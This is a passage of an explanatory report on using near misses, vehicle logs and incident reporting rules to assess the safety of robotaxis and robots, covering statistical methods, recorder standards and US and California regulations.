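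In a later paper, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) used two statistical methods to check whether the 100-Car near-crashes resembled the crashes. With both methods, they found a severe discrepancy for events in which a driver hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. They concluded that these crashes, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving traffic safety. Near misses can therefore be worth studying even when they poorly predict the crashes in a dataset, because the recorded crashes may not be the ones that matter most.

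The ratio also differs between studies. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in SHRP 2, a much larger American study of everyday driving. That is about 3.5 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. A company with 1,100 near misses would predict 100 crashes from the 100-Car ratio and about 310 from the SHRP 2 ratio. The studies may have differed in their definitions as well as their drivers. For example, counting more minor bumps as crashes would lower the number of near-crashes per crash even if people drove the same way.

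In July 2026, Virginia Tech published *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, which used 2,000 of the SHRP 2 near-crashes. Raters scored each one for severity, and the researchers compared them with crashes and with normal driving. They concluded that near-crashes are useful for studying high- and moderate-severity events, but that their usefulness for studying extreme crashes needs more research. Data of this kind cannot easily show whether near-crashes are useful for studying fatal crashes, because the worst crashes in these studies are severe but non-fatal.

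### Hard braking and crash rates on the same roads

A far larger study, which Guo co-wrote, compared roads instead of drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, January 2026) used data from Google's Android Auto, which connects phones to cars, to find where drivers braked hard. It compared the braking data with ten years of crash records for about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia.

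Road segments with hard braking were 18 times as common as segments with reported crashes, so braking data can cover many roads that have no usable crash record. In both Virginia and California, roads with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after accounting for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02.

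The model uses the logarithm of the braking rate. If that is the natural logarithm, the coefficient is an exponent:

crash rate ∝ (hard-braking rate)^coefficient

A road with twice as much hard braking would therefore have about 17% more crashes in Virginia, but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, as expected with about 1.7 million crashes in total, but the California effect is too small to be much use for forecasting. In the same model, a California segment with a ramp has about 3.5 times the crash rate of one without, so ramp locations would be more useful than braking data for predicting crashes there.

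Li and colleagues describe a short stretch of California freeway, where two busy freeways meet, that had over 80 crashes in ten years. Drivers braked hard there more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. This example makes hard braking look more useful than the California coefficient does, since the coefficient links a 70-fold increase in braking to only about a 9% increase in crashes. Most of the danger there probably comes from the ramps and merging traffic, which also cause the braking.

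The braking data were recent while the crashes went back years, so the study can only detect lasting differences, such as road layout. It can help a robotaxi company decide which roads need more testing, but it doesn't show that a software update that reduces hard braking also reduces crashes. Hard braking is sometimes the safest response, and a company that set out to reduce it could end up with cars that brake too late.

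### From time to collision to a crash forecast

A count gives every near miss the same weight, even though a car that stopped a metre short came closer to crashing than one that stopped ten metres short. Time to collision measures this difference. The simple version described earlier works when one car is directly behind another. At a junction, analysts can instead represent each vehicle as a rectangle, project the rectangles forward along the vehicles' current courses and calculate when they would touch.

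Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of contact from these measurements. It is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any in the data will happen. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river levels. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with applying it to crashes at urban junctions in 2006, without using crash records.

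Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, give a version with four steps:

1. Divide the driving into blocks, such as one encounter between two vehicles.
2. Find the shortest time to collision in each block, and put a minus sign in front of it. Higher values are now more dangerous, and contact is at zero.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised extreme value distribution to these values.
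4. Calculate how much of the curve lies at or above zero. This is the estimated chance of a crash in one block.

The formula for the last step is:

chance of a crash in a block = 1 − exp(−(1 − ξμ/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets where the curve is centred, σ sets how much the blocks vary and ξ sets how quickly the dangerous end of the curve thins out. When ξ is negative, the curve has an end point beyond which the probability is zero.

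Suppose the blocks are hours of driving, μ is −2 seconds and σ is 0.5 seconds. The forecast then depends on ξ:

| ξ | Closest 5% of hours come within | Estimated chance of a crash per hour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.7 seconds | 1 in 170 |
| −0.20 | 0.9 seconds | 1 in 3,100 |
| −0.25 | 0.95 seconds | Zero |

For example, if ξ = −0.20, the expression in brackets is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, and its fifth power is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100.

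The three curves are very similar where most of the data are. In each, half of the hours have a closest approach of less than about 1.8 seconds. But their forecasts range from a crash every week of continuous driving to no crashes. The uncertainty in real estimates of ξ can be much wider than the range in this table. For encounters between vehicles at junctions in Miami, Anis and colleagues estimated ξ at −0.68, with a 95% interval from −1.31 to −0.31.

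The method assumes that the blocks are independent and that conditions either stay the same or change in ways the model accounts for. It also assumes that the pattern is smooth enough to continue beyond the closest observed approach, so that a crash is just a more extreme near miss. If crashes happen in a different way, for example because the driver never saw the other car, researchers cannot use near misses to estimate how often they happen.

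### How well the forecasts match real crashes

Extreme value forecasting has had some success with human drivers. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce the test driving needed for automated vehicles. They describe work by Åsljung and colleagues in which the forecasts agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than conventional tests. However, the accuracy depended heavily on the measure of closeness. Betschinske and colleagues found the approach promising, but concluded that none of the methods they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

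*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares crash forecasts with police records for five junctions in Leeds. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times, with simulated drivers trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They applied extreme value theory to the close approaches, using every approach below a threshold instead of one from each block.

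When Liu and colleagues analysed each run separately and averaged the results, all five forecasts fell within the 95% range for each junction's real crash rate. The test was easy to pass because the junctions had so few crashes. For a junction with an average of one crash a year, any forecast between 0.21 and 2.92 would have passed. When they pooled the five runs before fitting the curve, only three forecasts passed, and the forecast for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Both analyses used the same simulated traffic, so the difference came entirely from the method of analysis.

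Liu and colleagues also tried simulated drivers that followed fixed rules, but the resulting forecasts were either zero or statistically invalid at all five junctions. These drivers keep a safe distance by design and never crashed in the simulation, and their closest approaches formed separate clusters instead of a smooth curve. Earlier studies had obtained useful forecasts from such drivers after adjusting them to match real traffic at the same junctions, but Liu and colleagues deliberately did not make this adjustment.

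The measure of closeness can even change which group looks safer. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) examines how human drivers pull in front of other vehicles in Waymo's data. Time to collision exists only when the gap is closing, and it was undefined for 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of self-driving cars. The study therefore used the size of the gap:

| Gap when the other car pulled in | In front of self-driving cars | In front of human drivers |
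|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Under 10 metres | 68.0% | 51.8% |

The self-driving cars had a smaller share of near misses with a 5-metre threshold but a larger share with a 10-metre threshold. Neither threshold is obviously right, since a safe gap depends on how fast both cars are going. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed such measures in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single one is valid for every kind of conflict.

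### Data from self-driving cars' sensors

Self-driving cars record the movements of everything around them, which makes them useful for studying near misses. Anis and colleagues used recordings from self-driving test cars at 28 locations along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, and included near misses with kerbs and medians as well as with other vehicles. Because the cars recorded all nearby traffic, the results describe the road and its mostly human drivers, not how safely the self-driving cars drove.

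Given one severe and one less severe encounter between vehicles, the model correctly predicted which would be more severe about 89% of the time on stretches of road and 82% of the time at junctions. This test compared near misses only with other near misses. The road's crash records did not give precise enough locations to compare the forecasts with real crashes.

The model also predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few milder ones. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* reports the same pattern in Waymo's data. This casts doubt on crash forecasts, because crashes are even more severe than the near misses the model already overpredicted. The Miami dataset was also deliberately skewed towards unusual and busy scenes, so it cannot give a crash rate for normal driving.

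### Why the ratios may not hold for machines

A self-driving car might have a different number of accidents per near miss than the people in these studies, even on the same roads, partly because it gets into different kinds of conflict. The 100-Car data showed 27 near-crashes per crash for conflicts with the vehicle ahead and 7 for all others. If software eliminated most conflicts with the vehicle ahead but left the others unchanged, near misses would fall by nearly half and crashes by only about a fifth.

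*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that self-driving cars have a different mix of crash types from human drivers. It also cites an analysis of California's reports from 2014 to 2017, in which most crashes were rear-end collisions where another vehicle hit a stationary or nearly stationary self-driving car. Counting how often the self-driving car came too close to the vehicle ahead would have been little help in predicting these collisions.

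Machines can also fail without any sign of an emergency. A human driver who notices a hazard late will usually brake or swerve, which leaves a clear trace in the data, but software that does not detect the hazard won't brake or swerve for it. If a robotaxi drives smoothly into a closed freeway lane, as Waymo's cars did, and no worker or barrier is in the way, the time to collision stays long and there is no hard braking, so the event would count as normal driving on both measures.

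This could also make extreme value forecasts far too optimistic. A car might keep at least two seconds from every vehicle it detects but completely fail to detect one vehicle in ten million. Its recorded approaches would show how cautious the software is when detection works, but almost nothing about how often detection fails, which determines the crash rate. Liu and colleagues' simulation had a similar problem because its drivers followed rules, and the distances they kept by design could not show how real drivers crash.

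One possible solution is to measure how close the software came to making a mistake, instead of how close the car came to another object. Betschinske and colleagues describe such a proposal for automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes when nothing is there. Engineers would record how close the system came to braking wrongly and use extreme value theory to estimate how often it will do so. A robotaxi company could try something similar for pedestrians that its software only just detected. This method would require the software's internal data, so an outside assessor could not use it without the company's help. It would also miss failures in which the software was wrong but assigned high confidence to its output.

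Large companies no longer have to borrow a ratio from human drivers. Waymo's fleet has about 34 reported crashes a week at its current mileage, by the earlier estimate, which is enough data to check whether places with more near misses per mile also have more crashes per mile. A company with that much data could repeat the check for each major software version and type of road. This would work for minor crashes but not for deaths, which would still be too rare. Until a company has done this, a fall in near misses is weak evidence for expanding, but a sharp rise is still a good reason to stop and investigate.

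### Using near misses to discover hazards

A company can use near misses to discover unknown hazards as well as to estimate a crash rate. Discovering hazards does not require a stable ratio between near misses and accidents. If a car drives into a closed lane once, the company knows that its software can make this mistake. It can look for the cause and correct it without knowing how many such events would happen before somebody was hurt.

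Aviation has used near misses in this way for decades. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has let pilots, air traffic controllers and others report near misses and safety concerns confidentially since 1976. If a pilot reports almost turning onto the wrong runway because of a confusing sign, the airport can replace the sign, even though voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating how often pilots make that mistake.

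To estimate a rate from near misses, a company has to count every one in the same way and know the exposure. To discover a hazard, it needs a detailed record of what happened, though a single event can be enough. It should also search for events that involved no close approach, such as entering a closed road, crossing a barrier line or passing a stopped school bus.

The company still has to decide which hazards are urgent. The harmless outcome is a poor guide because it may have been luck, though people often find it reassuring. The company would do better to replay the event in simulation with small changes. For example, engineers could put a worker in the closed lane and see whether the car stops. If the car drives into the worker in most of the replays, the company has a good reason to keep its cars away from lane closures, even if the fleet has never injured anyone there.

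Hazards may exist even when near-miss reporting finds none. A rare hazard may not have appeared yet, or the company may have recorded an event without recognising it as a near miss.

After correcting a fault, the company can check whether the same event happens again. Suppose its cars had been entering closed lanes about once in every 1,000 closures they approached. By the calculation used earlier for accident-free miles, about 3,000 closures without a repeat would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. The company should count closures instead of miles, because even millions of miles on streets without closures would not test the correction.

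## What logs must record to be usable as evidence

A company depends on its cars' logs to count how often the cars enter closed lanes and to find out why. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out that, without a human driver, the driving system could be the only source of information about a collision. Even if a passer-by can describe how a robotaxi moved, only its log can show what the software detected.

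### What an investigator needs

Suppose a robotaxi drives into a closed freeway lane and stops just short of a worker. To reconstruct the event, an investigator needs these records:

| Record | What the investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Software and map versions | Which other cars have the same fault, and whether the map showed the closure |
| Sensor inputs | Whether the cones and the worker were visible to the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners |
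| Detected objects | Whether the software recognised them, and as what |
| Options considered | Whether it considered staying out of the lane, and how it ranked that option |
| Commands and movement | Whether the car did what the software ordered |
| Messages from remote staff | Whether a person told the car to proceed |
| Synchronised time | The order in which all this happened |

Without the list of detected objects, the investigator could not tell whether the software failed to detect the cones or detected them and still classified the lane as open. Engineers would fix those two faults in different parts of the software. In some newer systems, a single neural network turns sensor inputs into driving commands and may produce no such list. Their logs must include the inputs and the exact software version so that engineers can run the network again.

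The clocks in a vehicle's log must agree closely because cars move quickly. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so if the camera clock and the brake clock differ by a tenth of a second, the investigator will misplace the car by about 3 metres. That could make it look as if the car braked before it detected the worker. The sampling rate matters too, because at that speed a car travels 14.5 metres between readings if the recorder takes two a second. In March 2026 the UN working group on vehicle recorders chose ten readings a second over two for the next version of its crash-recorder rules, according to notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Industry had opposed the higher rate as a burden.

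The log should also record operating conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes tagging every decision with the software version and the driving conditions, so that an assessor can pick out, for example, one version's record on dry city streets in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. The paper cites as a precedent a large American trial of connected vehicles that recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later labelled the road layout, lighting and weather.

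### Crash recorders and triggered logs

Most new cars already have an event data recorder, which saves data from a short period around a crash. These recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist (Chen and Hynd, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, 2025). A car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds of data, compared with 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's flight recorder (*Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020).

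Under the European rule for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, the data also omit the vehicle's identity, its location, and the date and time of the event. This protects drivers' privacy, but an investigator with only this data could not look up the map, the weather or the software version. An industry expert said at a UN session in April 2026 that the recorders were never intended as a research tool, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

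Storing everything a car records is expensive, so cars usually save detailed data only around a trigger and overwrite the rest. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, objects in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) to rules that require companies to retain non-essential data.

An April 2026 correction to the UN's draft rules for automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. A robotaxi that drives for ten hours and has ten triggers must save 140 seconds of images out of 36,000, or about 0.4%. The trigger rules determine whether that 0.4% includes a near miss.

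### How triggers decide which near misses anyone sees

Different triggers catch different events, as these invented examples show:

| Event | Airbag-level impact | Hard braking | Short time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a child and stops a metre away | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car brakes hard for a plastic bag it takes for a solid object | No | Yes | Yes |
| The car passes very close to a cyclist it has not detected | No | No | No |
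| The car drives smoothly into an empty closed lane | No | No | No |

The most worrying case is a cyclist the car fails to detect. The car calculates time to collision from the objects its software has detected, so it won't save the evidence of a near miss with that cyclist.

Choosing a measure of risk is difficult even for detected objects. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) argues that scenes with the same time to collision can differ substantially in risk. A trigger based on distance alone would catch most dangerous encounters, but Criticality Metrics' *Distance of Closest Encounter (DCE)* rates this measure's specificity as low because many close encounters are harmless.

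Regulators and industry have not settled the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists several European Commission proposals from late 2025 for a time-to-collision trigger, along with a position paper on the idea from carmakers and suppliers. By March 2026 the working group had left near misses to a second phase because, according to its notes, the concept and its contribution to safety still needed clarifying. The group put the second phase on its agenda again for October.

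In a paper on heavy vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the same industry associations argued that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months. They also called it an unreliable sign of a crash. The second objection does not rule out using it for near misses, in which a vehicle often brakes hard without crashing. The storage problem remains, but a company could reduce it by uploading saved data regularly.

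A company can catch more near misses by adding triggers that do not rely on the driving software, such as passenger complaints, requests to remote staff and police reports. It can also save a random sample of driving. If it saves 1%, a type of event that happens 300 times a year will appear in the sample about three times on average, with a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Someone still has to recognise the event in the saved data, perhaps with the help of detection software that is more accurate but too slow to run in the car.

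The trigger rules also need version numbers, because a company can compare near-miss counts from two software versions only if it applied the same rule to both.

### Replaying what would have happened

When a safety driver takes over or a backup system brakes, engineers use counterfactual replay to estimate what would otherwise have happened:

1. They load the log into a simulator, up to the moment before the intervention.
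2. They remove the intervention and let the same software version continue driving.
3. They simulate how other people would have responded.
4. They check whether anyone collides, and how hard.

Salako and Muhammad describe how Schwall and colleagues reconstructed such alternative paths from public-road data and in some cases also modelled changes in other road users' behaviour. If nobody intervened, engineers can usually tell from the rest of the log whether the danger was real, without running the simulation.

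The third step involves the most guesswork. Suppose a robotaxi starts to pull out of a side street and its safety driver stops it. Another car is 20 metres away, approaching at 10 metres per second. In the replay, the robotaxi pulls out and blocks the lane. If the other driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the result depends on how quickly they react:

| Other driver starts braking after | Result |
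|---|---|
| 1 second | Stops 1.7 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits the robotaxi at 6.3 metres per second |
| Never | Hits the robotaxi at 10 metres per second |

Without the takeover, a collision would have occurred if the other driver had needed more than about 1.2 seconds to react. The robotaxi's log cannot show how quickly that driver would have reacted, because the driver never had to. Engineers should therefore report the probability that the takeover prevented a collision, which is about 20% if a fifth of drivers would take longer than 1.2 seconds.

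Simpler assumptions can bias the result in either direction. If engineers leave the other car on its recorded path, it will drive straight into the robotaxi, and the takeover will look more valuable than it was. If they use simulated drivers who follow fixed safety rules, the takeover may look unnecessary. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of Leeds junctions, for example, the rule-following drivers never crashed.

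Replay also requires a detailed log. Salako and Muhammad include an invented log extract in which two moments have almost the same time to collision, 3.08 and 3.07 seconds, but intervening was necessary in only one of them. An investigator with only speeds and distances would have little chance of telling them apart.

### What a missing detail can cost

Replay shows whether a safety monitor, the backup software that decides when to intervene, made a mistake, and whether that mistake was a false alarm (an unnecessary intervention) or a missed danger (a failure to intervene). In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad calculated what an assessor loses if the log records that the monitor failed but not which type of mistake it made.

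They used conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. Before operation, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions, and believes that each type of error happens at least once per 10^15 decisions. The assessor wants 95% confidence in an upper limit on the total error rate.

As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log includes the extra detail, because there are no errors to classify.

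Now suppose the monitor makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor's confidence falls, and the number of further correct decisions that would restore it to 95% depends on the log:

| What the assessor knows and assumes | Further correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The type of error is unknown | About 10 billion |
| The type is known, and each type happens at least once in 10^15 decisions | About 10 trillion |
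| The type is known, but a good monitor might never make that type of error | No number is enough |

The coarse log makes the task look about a thousand times easier than it is. With it, the assessor compares a monitor that just meets the target with one just above the limit. Their total error rates are almost the same, so a single error is only slightly more likely to come from the one above the limit.

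If the log shows that the error was a false alarm, the assessor has to consider another possibility. A good monitor's errors might be almost all missed dangers, with a false alarm only once in 10^15 decisions. A bad monitor might raise false alarms about 110,000 times as often, so this one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. Correct decisions then have to shift the odds back by the same factor:

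further correct decisions ≈ ln(110,000) / difference between the two total error rates

Dividing the logarithm, 11.6, by the difference, about 8.3 × 10^−13, gives about 14 trillion, which matches the rounded figure in the table. In the last row, a good monitor might be one that never raises a false alarm. A single false alarm rules out that possibility, so the assessor's worst-case confidence falls to zero.

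If each car drove ten hours a day and its monitor made ten decisions a second, a fleet of 3,871 cars, the number in Waymo's freeway recall, would make 10 billion decisions in about a week and 10 trillion in about 20 years. An assessor with the coarse log might approve further expansion after a week.

The gap between the figures matters more than their exact values, which are worst cases. Salako and Muhammad chose the targets as illustrations and did not convert errors per decision into crashes per mile. They also treated the decisions as independent, although ten decisions in one second about the same cyclist are nearly identical. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence rose at first and then fell as error-free decisions accumulated, because a very long run without errors could mean that conditions had stayed easy. Their model also assumes that every label is correct,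 which counterfactual replay cannot guarantee.

The result could give companies a reason to keep vague logs, since a vague log appears to require less evidence. Salako and Muhammad offer a method that ensures omitting the error type can never make a monitor look better. The assessor calculates the confidence for every combination of error types that fits the log and uses the lowest. If the log records two errors without their types, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each.

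### Current recorder rules

The most important new rule, which is not yet in force, is a UN framework for automated driving. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved it in June 2026, and UN News reported that it requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. The United Nations (2026) sent countries the draft regulation, No. 185, on July 30. They adopt it by default unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping already requires vehicles to store data.

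The UN forum also approved a parallel text for countries that use a different approval system, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to incorporate all or part of such a text into its own rules. The text does not bind American companies unless the United States adopts it.

Both texts rely more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Good logs therefore matter more, and postponing near-miss recording leaves a serious gap. A regulator would have detailed collision data but might have to rely on whichever near misses the company chose to report.

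China's mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. At a UN session that month, China's representative said the country's wider regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle-approval law. They could apply to some robots, depending on whether the AI performs a safety function and which product law covers the machine. The duties for AI built into regulated products are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

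### The ethical black box for robots

Most robots have nothing like a car's crash recorder. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed giving every robot an "ethical black box", modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a rugged, secure unit that continuously records the date and time, sensor inputs, commands to the motors and the robot's internal status. For a social robot such as Pepper, a humanoid that talks to people, the record would include its position and the state of its internet connection. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presents a draft open standard.

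The name comes from a more ambitious idea. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that if a robot has software for weighing the ethics of its actions, the recorder should save each step of that reasoning so that an investigator can find out why it chose wrongly. This would work well for a robot that follows written rules, but it would be harder with a large neural network, because people cannot read the reasons for its choice from its internal numbers.

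The proposed recorder overwrites older data, as a flight recorder does. Investigators usually know at once that an aircraft has crashed, but a family might notice a bruise on an elderly relative three days after a home robot caused it. If the recorder held only one day of data, the evidence would already be gone. A robot therefore needs to save data automatically when it detects unexpected contact, and to have a simple button that lets residents save the last few hours.

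### Integrity, access and privacy

The company that built the machine usually holds the log, and it may be liable for what the log shows. The draft UN text requires protection against unauthorised access and manipulation, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

One common way to detect tampering is to give each record a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's hash. If someone changes an old record, its hash and all later ones no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outside body, which can keep it without seeing the data. Hashes do not help if nothing triggered a recording or if the company discloses only part of an event, as the robotaxi company Cruise did in 2023.

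Investigators also need to be able to read the data. The 2026 UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. Without one, an investigator might need software from the company under investigation to read the data.

How long a company should keep a log depends on what the log is used for. A few days of continuous data may be enough to investigate a complaint, but saved near misses are useful for much longer. If a company deletes them after six months, it cannot apply a new near-miss rule to records from last year's software, and it may not notice that a rare event has happened before.

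Storing recordings for longer puts privacy at greater risk, especially in homes. A robot's cameras and microphones could record residents undressing or arguing, children visiting, and the hours when the house is empty. If a company kept only the outlines of the people the robot detected, an investigator could not check whether it failed to detect someone. A better compromise is to keep the full recording encrypted on the robot for a short time, and to release the relevant minutes only after an incident and with the residents' consent. Lawmakers or courts would still have to decide what happens when a visitor is injured and a resident refuses consent.

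## Who must report incidents, and what the reports leave out

Reporting rules determine what regulators, competitors and the public learn from a company's logs. Most mandatory schemes for automated vehicles cover crashes but not near misses. Aviation's best-known source of near-miss reports is voluntary and protects the people who report.

### The US federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, has required named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to self-driving systems and to driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) counts 106 named companies, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators.

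A company must report a crash if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on what happened:

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A self-driving vehicle was involved and any vehicle needed towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
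| Any other self-driving crash with more than $1,000 of damage | 15th of the next month |
| A self-driving crash with less damage, if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month |

The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, because NHTSA's staff often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and stopped requiring reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving one.

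The exemption for minor crashes removes some useful evidence. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind bumps into it, causing $800 of damage. The robotaxi did not hit anything, so the company does not have to report the crash, even though the robotaxi's mistake caused it.

In late 2024, the incoming president's transition team recommended repealing the order because it considered the data collection excessive, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would keep the order unchanged and planned to make it a permanent regulation. Without that regulation or another extension, the order will expire in April 2028.

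### What the federal reports cannot show

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies do not have to report a robotaxi that stops just short of a child or drives into an empty closed lane. The public learned of Waymo's closed-lane events late. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses, but it declined because this would increase the reporting burden. NHTSA can still investigate events without a crash if it learns of them from a complaint, a news report or the company.

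The order does not require companies to report mileage either. If one company reports 50 crashes and another 100, nobody can tell from the reports which has the higher crash rate. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system for defects, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one crash can be enough to expose a fault, but crash counts without mileage are less helpful to a city deciding whether to welcome a larger fleet.

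Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version's name, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the crash description. The first two help define a stage of a rollout. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether crashes became more common after an update or whether the car was operating in conditions it was not approved for. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, argued that details of crashes on public roads should rarely be confidential.

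Another weakness is that the duty to report begins only when a company learns of a crash. Consumer Reports cites Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system involved in two fatal crashes. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Ford was already collecting vehicle data to evaluate the system, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash data.

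Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that it covers information from any source. The definition still doesn't cover crashes the company has no information about.

The rule also makes companies that monitor their cars closely look worse. Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes by late 2024, including 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the rule. According to Engadget's summary, law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more real-time crash data than other companies. Both would raise its count even if its system were no more dangerous. Differences in data collection matter less for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them closely.

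The reports have not reliably distinguished driver-assistance systems from self-driving ones. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labelled one as the other, in both directions, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

### California's 2026 rules

California's April 2026 rules require companies to report more than the federal order does. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must now send crash reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) whether they are testing or running a commercial service. They must keep reporting crashes even if the federal government abolishes its order. They must also report their mileage, so the DMV can calculate crash rates.

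The rules replace disengagement reports with three narrower kinds:

| Report | What it covers | Who must file it |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Test fleets and commercial services |
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Test fleets and commercial services |
| Braking event | The car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph | Test fleets only |

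The reports each omit some important events. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But a car that blocked a road for ten minutes and then drove away by itself would not count as immobilised in the new reports to the DMV. These reports are still an improvement, because the DMV previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

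Companies must file a system-failure report only when there is a malfunction. Suppose a test car's sensors and computers are all working, but it steers towards a cyclist and the safety driver takes over. The old rules counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to intervene, but under the new rules the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

Braking events are the closest of the three to a near-miss count. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. The company reports where the car braked and what object its software identified as the reason. A computer can apply this definition identically to every fleet, but the definition excludes residential streets with a 25 mph limit, where a car is particularly likely to brake for a child.

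The larger gap is that commercial services do not have to report braking events. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to report 12 months of these events. Once the company has the permit and begins expanding, the DMV stops receiving this data for the commercial fleet, just as the fleet becomes large enough for the data to be most useful.

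The DMV can also send notices that require a company to provide information about traffic violations or risky vehicle behaviour, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary. It can restrict a fleet as well. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. The company must then pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as dangerous. According to the California State Assembly paper, police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not be able to tell if a company fails to forward a notice.

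The rules are in force, but the Teamsters union is suing over the part that allows driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

### Britain, the UN rules and the EU AI Act

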